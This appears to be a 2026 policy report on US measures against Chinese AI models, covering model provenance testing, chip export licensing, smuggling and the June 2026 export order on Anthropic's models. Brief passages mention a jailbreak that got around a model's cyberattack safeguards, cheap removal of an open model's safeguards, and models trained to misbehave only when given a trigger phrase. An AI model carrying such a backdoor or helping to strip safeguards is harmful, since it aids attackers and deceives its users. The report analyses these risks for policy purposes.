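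Pressure for a listing grew in September, when three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American systems. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not listed any developer for distillation.

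A listing would hurt a developer that needs American chips or software, but it would not stop Americans from downloading its models, because the list restricts exports from the United States. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its latest open-weight model.

By November the administration was considering a milder measure that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use. It hoped to discourage their use without angering industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. On 20 November, the day President Trump returned from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, two House committees published a critical report on these models. The committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,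 but not from the whole economy. They also proposed an AI bill of materials and systematic testing of Chinese models, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

### Whether a wider ban would help

In their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect Chinese AI to be harder to remove, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that developers are tightening their licences and that Beijing may limit foreign access to its best models.

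The comparison is only partly right. A company that already has a model's weights can keep running them whatever the developer or the Chinese government decides. It could lose access to the next version, and it could lose the legal right to use the old one if the licence allows that right to be withdrawn. Replacing a model can take months, according to the committees, but a company can begin with new products and needs no new equipment.

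Misuse is a weaker argument for an import ban, because a rule about which models American businesses may buy would not deter criminals. The committees report that Zhipu's latest model can build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and that someone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power. They also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. To stop this kind of misuse, a government would have to prevent the developer from publishing the weights, and only China's government can readily do that.

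The main argument against banning Chinese models is their price. They often perform nearly as well as more expensive American ones, and in October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, all use Chinese open-weight models. A ban would raise their costs, and the increase might be greatest for small firms that cannot afford the leading American services.

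China might also retaliate. Its commerce ministry called the DHS order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The House committees want to address the price problem by supporting cheaper American models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

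### Why a border cannot stop a download

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. It can be downloaded in about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. An encrypted download looks much like any other large transfer, so a network operator can usually see which site the file came from but not what it contains.

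A government could order internet providers to block the sites that host a banned model. Users could still get it from copies elsewhere or through a VPN. Hosting sites in the country could search for the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, and so does compressing the model, which people routinely do so that it runs on cheaper computers. The sites would need another way to recognise altered copies.

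Governments have more control over what happens after the download. They can check what their own agencies buy, make cloud companies stop offering a model, and require a licence for products that contain it. These measures would affect a hospital supplier but not a hobbyist running the model at home. The vehicle rule works the same way, since BIS blocks the sale of cars containing Chinese code but does not try to stop that code from entering the country on a laptop.

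### Tracing a model into a medical device

Suppose a firm in a certified country sells a bedside monitor that summarises a patient's readings for nurses. The firm built the monitor's software from an open-weight model from an uncertified country, then tuned it on answers generated by a second company's model. It bought those answers from a data broker. An importing country wants to know whether the monitor breaks its ban on uncertified AI.

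| Step | What record exists | What a test could reveal | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer in the uncertified country trains a model and publishes it | A download page and licence, and the developer's training logs | Whether other models' weights descend from this one | The developer refuses to show its logs |
| A stranger compresses it and uploads it under a new name | An account name and perhaps a note of the original | A link to the original, if the tester compares the weights | The account is false and the note is missing |
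| The firm downloads the renamed copy | The hosting site's logs and the firm's own files | Nothing new | The site is abroad or has deleted its logs |
| The firm tunes it on 50,000 bought answers | The broker's invoice and the second company's customer logs | Perhaps a resemblance in style to the second model | The broker collected the answers through false accounts |
| The firm exports the monitor | Papers for the medical regulator and a customs declaration | The original model's identity, with some risk of error | The customs papers mention only a patient monitor |

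If the firm filled out its bill of materials honestly, it would list the renamed copy and the broker but not the original model, because the firm may not know what that was. If the importing country punished only firms that knew or should have known the model's origin, as the vehicle rule does, this firm might escape punishment. A stricter country could refuse any product whose maker cannot name the original developer, but that would also shut out firms that had used a harmless model with poor records.

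Tests of whether two models are related can fill some of the gaps. Developers start training from random numbers, and traces of that starting point survive later tuning. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used these traces to compare the weights of 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible. A second version of their method also worked when someone had disguised the weights or retrained individual layers. To test the monitor's model this way, an inspector would need the weights of the suspected original and the firm's own weights, which the firm may regard as a trade secret.

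Without the weights, an inspector can only ask the model questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether one model was descended from another by checking whether their answers were more alike than those of unrelated models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of those the method flagged were descendants, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all descendants. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. A monitor that answers only medical questions would also give an inspector less to compare.

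Those error rates could cause trouble at a border, where most products would not contain a banned model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 imported devices do, and a test catches 85 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would correctly flag about 43 devices and wrongly flag 19, so nearly a third of the accusations would be false. The test would still be useful for deciding which firms' model weights to examine.

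A more certain method uses the order in which a model saw its training data, since models tend to retain examples from later in training better. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 tuned versions of open models. For all but six, such a close match with the original's training order would occur by chance less than about once in 100 million times. But the tester needs to know that order, and a developer in an uncertified country has little reason to disclose it.

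The answers from the second company's model are much harder to trace. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which of several known models had been used to train a smaller one. Shared phrases were unreliable evidence, but grammatical patterns helped. An inspector would not normally have a short list of candidate models. The second company might have better evidence in its own logs, but the US security agencies' findings suggest that customers trying to copy a model often hide their identities.

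A firm could also avoid the weight tests by training a new model from scratch on the banned model's answers, since the new weights would share no starting point with the old ones. The Senate's clause on derivative models covers some of this, but such training would be hard to prove, just as it was hard for the ozone treaty's members to prove that electronics had been cleaned in CFCs. The clause would also need a clear limit on how much training counts as substantial, because text written by AI is now common on the internet and most new models have probably learned a little from models in several countries.

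### A ban on origin or a ban on failure

The vehicle rule and the DHS order exclude software because of who made it, so a Chinese developer could fix every known fault in its product and still lose the sale. Suppose the developer earns $40 million a year in a country and could meet that country's safety standard for $5 million. It has good reason to spend the money if the country bans only products that fail the standard. But if the country bans all Chinese products, the developer loses the $40 million either way and may as well save the $5 million. BIS can authorise a transaction banned under the vehicle rule if the importer reduces the risk enough, but improving the product is not enough on its own.

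South Korea's treatment of DeepSeek shows how a condition on market access can work. In February 2025, the country's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended because of how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. The change concerned data rather than dangerous abilities and cost little to make, so the case doesn't show that a developer would accept an expensive safety standard.

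MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety testing as any other model. Such testing would also catch a dangerous American model, which a ban on Chinese models would miss. If the monitor itself had to pass the test, an inspector would not need to trace which models it was derived from. For an open-weight model, much of the pressure to comply would fall on the firms that build products with it, because the original developer may earn nothing from downloads. Those firms could retrain the model until it passed or choose another one.

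Tests are less useful against a danger that depends on who controls the product. A car's software may be harmless when tested, but its maker may later send an update on a government's orders. BIS therefore has a reasonable case for considering ownership when the supplier stays connected to the car. The case is weaker for a downloaded model that outsiders cannot update. But the House committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss, and a developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase.

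The IAIO's proposed import rule falls between the two kinds of ban because it is based on country of origin but lets a country regain access through reform. If the United States kept its bans on Chinese technology after China passed the audit, Chinese developers would have much less reason to press for reform.

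## American licences for AI chips sold abroad

BIS, the bureau that keeps Chinese software out of American cars, also decides which foreign buyers may have American AI chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences for exporting the most advanced chips to China. In January 2025 it extended the requirement to most of the world, with easier terms for data-centre operators that met security standards, but it abandoned the extension after four months. The extension was probably the closest any government has come to making chip exports depend on certification.

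The foreign direct product rule also lets BIS control goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia may need an American licence.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

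### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) appeared five days before President Biden left office. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it sorted destinations into three tiers:

| Destination | What buyers could get |
|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Most other countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
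| China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Almost nothing |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards a country's limit. A middle-tier government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with the United States.

For certain transactions, recipients in the top tier also had to certify that they would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside the favoured group, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. If the chips totalled more than 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

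Data-centre operators could avoid the national limits by getting BIS's approval. An approved company from the United States or another top-tier country could build in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. But it could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. An approved company from a middle-tier country could build capacity equal to about 320,000 H100s in each country by the end of 2027.

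To qualify, an operator had to meet the cybersecurity standard for sensitive American government data, guard its buildings, vet its staff and limit its dependence on Chinese suppliers. The model for these rules was a 2024 programme for vetting foreign data centres, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Operators in that programme must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

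An operator's approval was effectively a certificate, but a country's tier depended on American alliances and judgements about risk, so Poland could not move into the top tier by passing an audit. The security conditions were meant to stop theft and keep computing power from China. They did not require an operator's customers to test their models, so a developer could have trained a dangerous model in an approved data centre.

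In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS said that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, even though goods move freely within the EU. Nvidia argued that buyers who could not get its chips would turn to Chinese suppliers.

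### Deals in place of tiers

For the next eighteen months, the Trump administration decided most large sales one at a time. In May 2025 it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates build a very large AI campus with American chips, and the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, under security and reporting conditions.

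Its policy on China changed more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25 per cent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP. Among other conditions, a seller had to show that American customers would not wait longer for their chips.

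A draft reported in early 2026 would have brought back something like tiers and reportedly required agreements between governments for the largest purchases, but BIS did not adopt it. In August, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) described a cut-down version of the Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry in September.

Two other programmes encouraged exports. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, offers government support, including finance, to groups of companies that sell complete packages of chips, models and software abroad. The companies must still get any required export licences. Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply chain for AI from minerals to data centres. Its early members included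 Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore.

Neither programme certifies countries. Pax Silica may develop a way to check how members use chips, since Avellar and Grunewald report that G42 is working on a framework to make that use more transparent. But membership doesn't guarantee easy access to chips, as Singapore's experience in November 2026 showed.

### The rule of November 2026

Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent them abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

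The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts remote access by controlling the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

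"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, or 570 chips at the 21,000 TPP ceiling in the January rule. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would take about five months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than four years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented chips, but smaller models can still be trained this way.

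A Chinese company might rent 700 chips at each of several data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the data centres as a group if they are networked to work as one. The company would need such links to train one large model across the sites, but not to answer users' questions with a finished model, because each site could run its own copy. This fits a prediction by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad.

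The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This spares some large and fairly harmless customers. However, the same chips can train a language model, so an operator would have to notice if a customer switched to training one.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these reports as monthly. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. The exemption may be reasonable if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

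If a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department will consider restricting imports from it, requiring more licences or lowering its status under American export controls. Like the proposed IAIO, the department could use restrictions on both imports and exports to make a government enforce rules on AI. But the rule's summary gives no test for getting a country off the list of five, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting one other official.

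The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

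### How many chips reached China anyway

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.5 million H100s at one kilowatt per chip, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, or fewer of the newer chips, which draw more power.

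Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server with eight AI chips costs $400,000, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

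The records make large-scale diversion likely, but they are not enough to calculate its exact scale. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, and some of the expensive servers may have contained H200-class chips that BIS had licensed. SemiAnalysis bases its 1.5-gigawatt estimate partly on private sources that outsiders cannot check.

Prosecutions have covered only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That sum would buy about 5,000 H100s at the 2025 price. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the scheme diverted servers worth at least $510 million within a few weeks in 2025.

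Smuggling and renting can also overlap. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The company also rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, which was generally legal before November.

The new rule affected the market within a week. Sellers were offering thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, some originally meant for data centres that would have served Chinese customers, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by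 AIAIAI.FYI. Before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

These reactions show that many operators and lenders took the rule seriously, but not that fewer chips will reach China. A data centre that has lost its Chinese tenants may sell its chips to a smuggler, and a reporter still found B300 servers for sale in Shenzhen in late November. The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies can legally build data centres and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

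Chinese developers say that a shortage of chips slows them down. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that chip bans, not money, were his company's main problem. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. Developers may blame the controls for delays that have other causes. Although the controls have slowed Chinese developers, the best Chinese models are still only some months behind the leading American ones.

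### Whether controls speed up China's own chips

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls help Huawei. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and their programmers learn to write software for those chips. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its next generation of chips. If this goes far enough, the United States will lose the sales and the power to attach conditions to them.

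Early controls offer some support for this view. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that the first limits relied too much on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or make adjustable after the sale. Regulators also underestimated how much developers could do by combining many weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometres.

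Supporters of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022 and would continue without them. In 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Supporters also point out that Chinese factories lack equipment, above all ASML's most advanced machines, rather than customers. If Chinese companies want two million AI chips and Huawei can make only 600,000, banning Nvidia's chips lets Huawei charge more but doesn't increase the number it can make that year.

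Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026. An American official had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output that year would provide about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that this would fall to 2 per cent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Critics of the controls could answer that forecasters have underestimated Huawei before.

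Both sides may be right over different periods. In the next few years, a shortage of equipment limits Chinese output however high demand is. Over ten years, high prices and a protected market could pay for the missing equipment. Controls on chips therefore work better alongside controls on the machines that make them. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, because it gives manufacturers fewer ways to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip.

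### Checking where chips are and who uses them

A licence has little value if nobody can tell whether the buyer keeps its promises. Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods for checking this, all of which governments could introduce within about a year, and rated how well each would detect a violation. The ratings are their own judgement, since nobody has tested all ten methods against determined smugglers.

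| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Sellers can forge them |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Visits are slow and costly |
| Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | AI can generate false video |
| Directing a live video tour | Medium | Staff can stage the scene |
| Recalling random chips | High | BIS has no register to pick them from |
| Measuring response times | High | The chip must be running and online |
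| Checking the buyer's owners | Medium | Shell companies can hide them |
| Auditing those checks | Medium | Exporters can leave out customers |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
| Auditing the computing power that cloud companies provide | Medium | A customer can use several companies |

Even an on-site inspection can miss smuggling. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that the smugglers filled a facility with non-working copies of servers that were already in China and labelled the copies with the right serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm who their guides are and check that the machines work.

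Measuring response times would be a cheaper way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends a coded message to the chip, which answers using a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 5 milliseconds there and back, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds.

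Adding a delay makes a chip seem farther away, which could hide its location but not prove that it is in Singapore. A smuggler might do better with an unusually fast private line, because ordinary networks are slower than the theoretical limit and inspectors have to allow for that. A smuggler could also take control of the trusted server. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing such a system.

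Recalling chips at random would also cover those that are switched off. BIS would choose serial numbers and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to an American embassy or a similar office. If a company has secretly sold 10 per cent of its chips and BIS asks for 20, the chance that the company still has all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent, so it would probably get caught. If it has sold only 1 per cent, the chance that it still has all 20 rises to 82 per cent. A smuggler might also fly a missing chip back from China in time. BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and foreign resellers might not help to build it.

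Knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Exporters and cloud companies can check a customer's owners and directors against government blacklists, but a new shell company won't be listed. Since the November rule, operators have had to check whether their customers have Chinese parent companies, and they may lose money if they find one.

Learning what a customer does with the chips is harder still. A cloud company can calculate how much computation it has sold by multiplying the number of chips by their average speed and the time in use. For example, 500 chips averaging 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days would perform about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the customer divides the work equally among five companies, each sees only a fifth of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies should share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

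*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from data centres that cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who try to disguise their work. Software cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation by electricity use alone. Chips that securely count their own operations would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

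BIS also lacks the staff and technology to do much of this itself. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald consider too little to make up the shortfall. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to inspect data centres and review exporters' customer checks. This would make the licence system more like certification, and an international body could later use the same auditors and methods. But if exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, as the EU's notified bodies do.

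### When the conditions keep changing

If an operator in Malaysia spent $60 million on better security and earned an extra $20 million a year once approved, the approval would have to last three years for the operator to recover its investment. The Diffusion Rule offered this kind of approval but lasted only four months, too short for operators to benefit. An operator that remembers this will probably wait, or spend the money on lobbying for an exemption. A government deciding whether to pass a new law in exchange for chips has the same problem, since its parliament may need more than four months to pass it.

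Morrison Foerster describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter American controls since 2022, despite reversals, so a buyer can at least expect close ties to Chinese customers to be a disadvantage. BIS needs some freedom to revise its thresholds as chips improve, but it could still promise that an approved operator keeps its status for a fixed period.

A law would be harder to reverse than a rule. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Act would give BIS explicit power over foreign access to controlled chips through the internet. In March a House committee unanimously approved another bill, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The first bill had not become law by early December.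 Neither bill would set out what a foreign country must do to qualify for chips.

Commercial demands also weaken the conditions. Taking 25 per cent of the revenue does not make an H200 any safer in China, and a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve it. If payment is enough to secure a licence, foreign governments may conclude that the danger was never the main concern. Allies that also make chips or chip-making equipment then have less reason to give up their own sales. And a country that wants chips may offer to invest in American data centres, which requires no work from its regulators, instead of adopting safety rules and letting foreigners check that it enforces them.

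## Export limits on AI models and the G7 plan for trusted partners

Until June 2026, American export licensing for AI applied in practice only to chips. The Diffusion Rule would also have covered model weights, but BIS never enforced it. In June, BIS used its licensing powers against two finished models that foreigners accessed over the internet.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to DW. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in computer code, which helps attackers as well as defenders. An Amazon researcher then told management about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that might help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive passed this on to the government, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions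 Remain*.

On 12 June BIS ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Anthropic said that the jailbreak worked on models that had been on the market for months.

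Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners", reportedly major American companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable was available worldwide again by 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

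The order was aimed at foreigners, but in practice it pressured an American developer to change its product. No foreign government had caused the problem, and none could have ended the ban by reforming its laws. Under the IAIO proposal, by contrast, a country loses access to AI exports because of failings in its own regulation, so it can regain access by fixing them.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement, but a developer has little choice about a review if it expects an export ban for refusing. By October, Lawfare was describing the result as a de facto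 licensing system.

This kind of review could be the basis for a certificate if other countries knew what it covered. But in November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A foreign regulator therefore cannot tell whether passing the review means that a model is safe to admit or only that the American government had no objection to it.

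### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

BIS acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it covered foreigners from every country and did not mention any military-intelligence use. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

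American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a firm in Boston gives a French engineer controlled source code, it may have exported the code to France. But the rule applies only if the firm actually releases the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not enough. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and even its November rule on rented chips controls only the hardware.

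The government's best reply is probably that access to Fable's answers gives away part of the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of them, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can, with much effort, work back from it to the source code. This is a fair reading of the rules, but it may understate the practical problem. If the American security agencies' accusations against DeepSeek and others are right, distillation already happens on a large scale.

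The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, in which a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That might cover instructions for building a missile part, but it would not easily justify banning a whole model, because most of its answers have nothing to do with weapons.

One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. If the United States wanted to deny AI services to uncertified countries for years, it would need a firmer legal basis, preferably a statute that defines model access as something the government can license.

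### Sorting users by nationality

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. The order also treated permanent residents like citizens, so a foreign passport would not have shown whether a customer could use Fable. A French citizen with an American green card would have been allowed to use it, but not a French student on a visa.

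If a developer has 20 million users, half of them foreign, and its document checks catch 99 per cent of the foreigners, 100,000 will still get through. Each of them could put the developer in breach of the order. Other companies also build products on these models, and the developer may never learn who uses those products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for this.

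Even perfect checks would have been a poor defence against the jailbreak, because an American criminal could still have used it and a foreign hospital would have lost a tool for finding weaknesses in its own systems. Lutnick's list of partners was more practical because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees. An organisation can vet its staff and lose its access if they misuse the model. A certification scheme that restricted services would probably also have to select customers by organisation, or by the country where they are established, although shell companies can disguise both.

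The episode also showed how quickly a government can cut off a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide within a day, without help from a customs service. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are published. Export restrictions therefore fall mainly on models whose developers are best able to monitor users and fix faults.

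### What the G7 leaders discussed in Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the order. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), several delegates discussed an exemption with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, over the opening dinner. The exemption would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

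President Emmanuel Macron of France then led talks on the idea with the other leaders and technology executives, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports. The leaders' closing statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI, but they were still discussing the idea when the summit ended, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

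The plan would work very differently depending on whether the trusted partners were countries or companies. If they were countries, each government would presumably have to vouch for everyone who used the models there, and the United States would have to judge whether that government could keep its promise. That would resemble jurisdictional certification. If they were companies, the scheme would be closer to the Diffusion Rule's approval of data-centre operators, and a bank in a badly regulated country could qualify through its own security. Lutnick's list, issued about ten days after the dinner, followed the second approach, though reportedly only for Americans.

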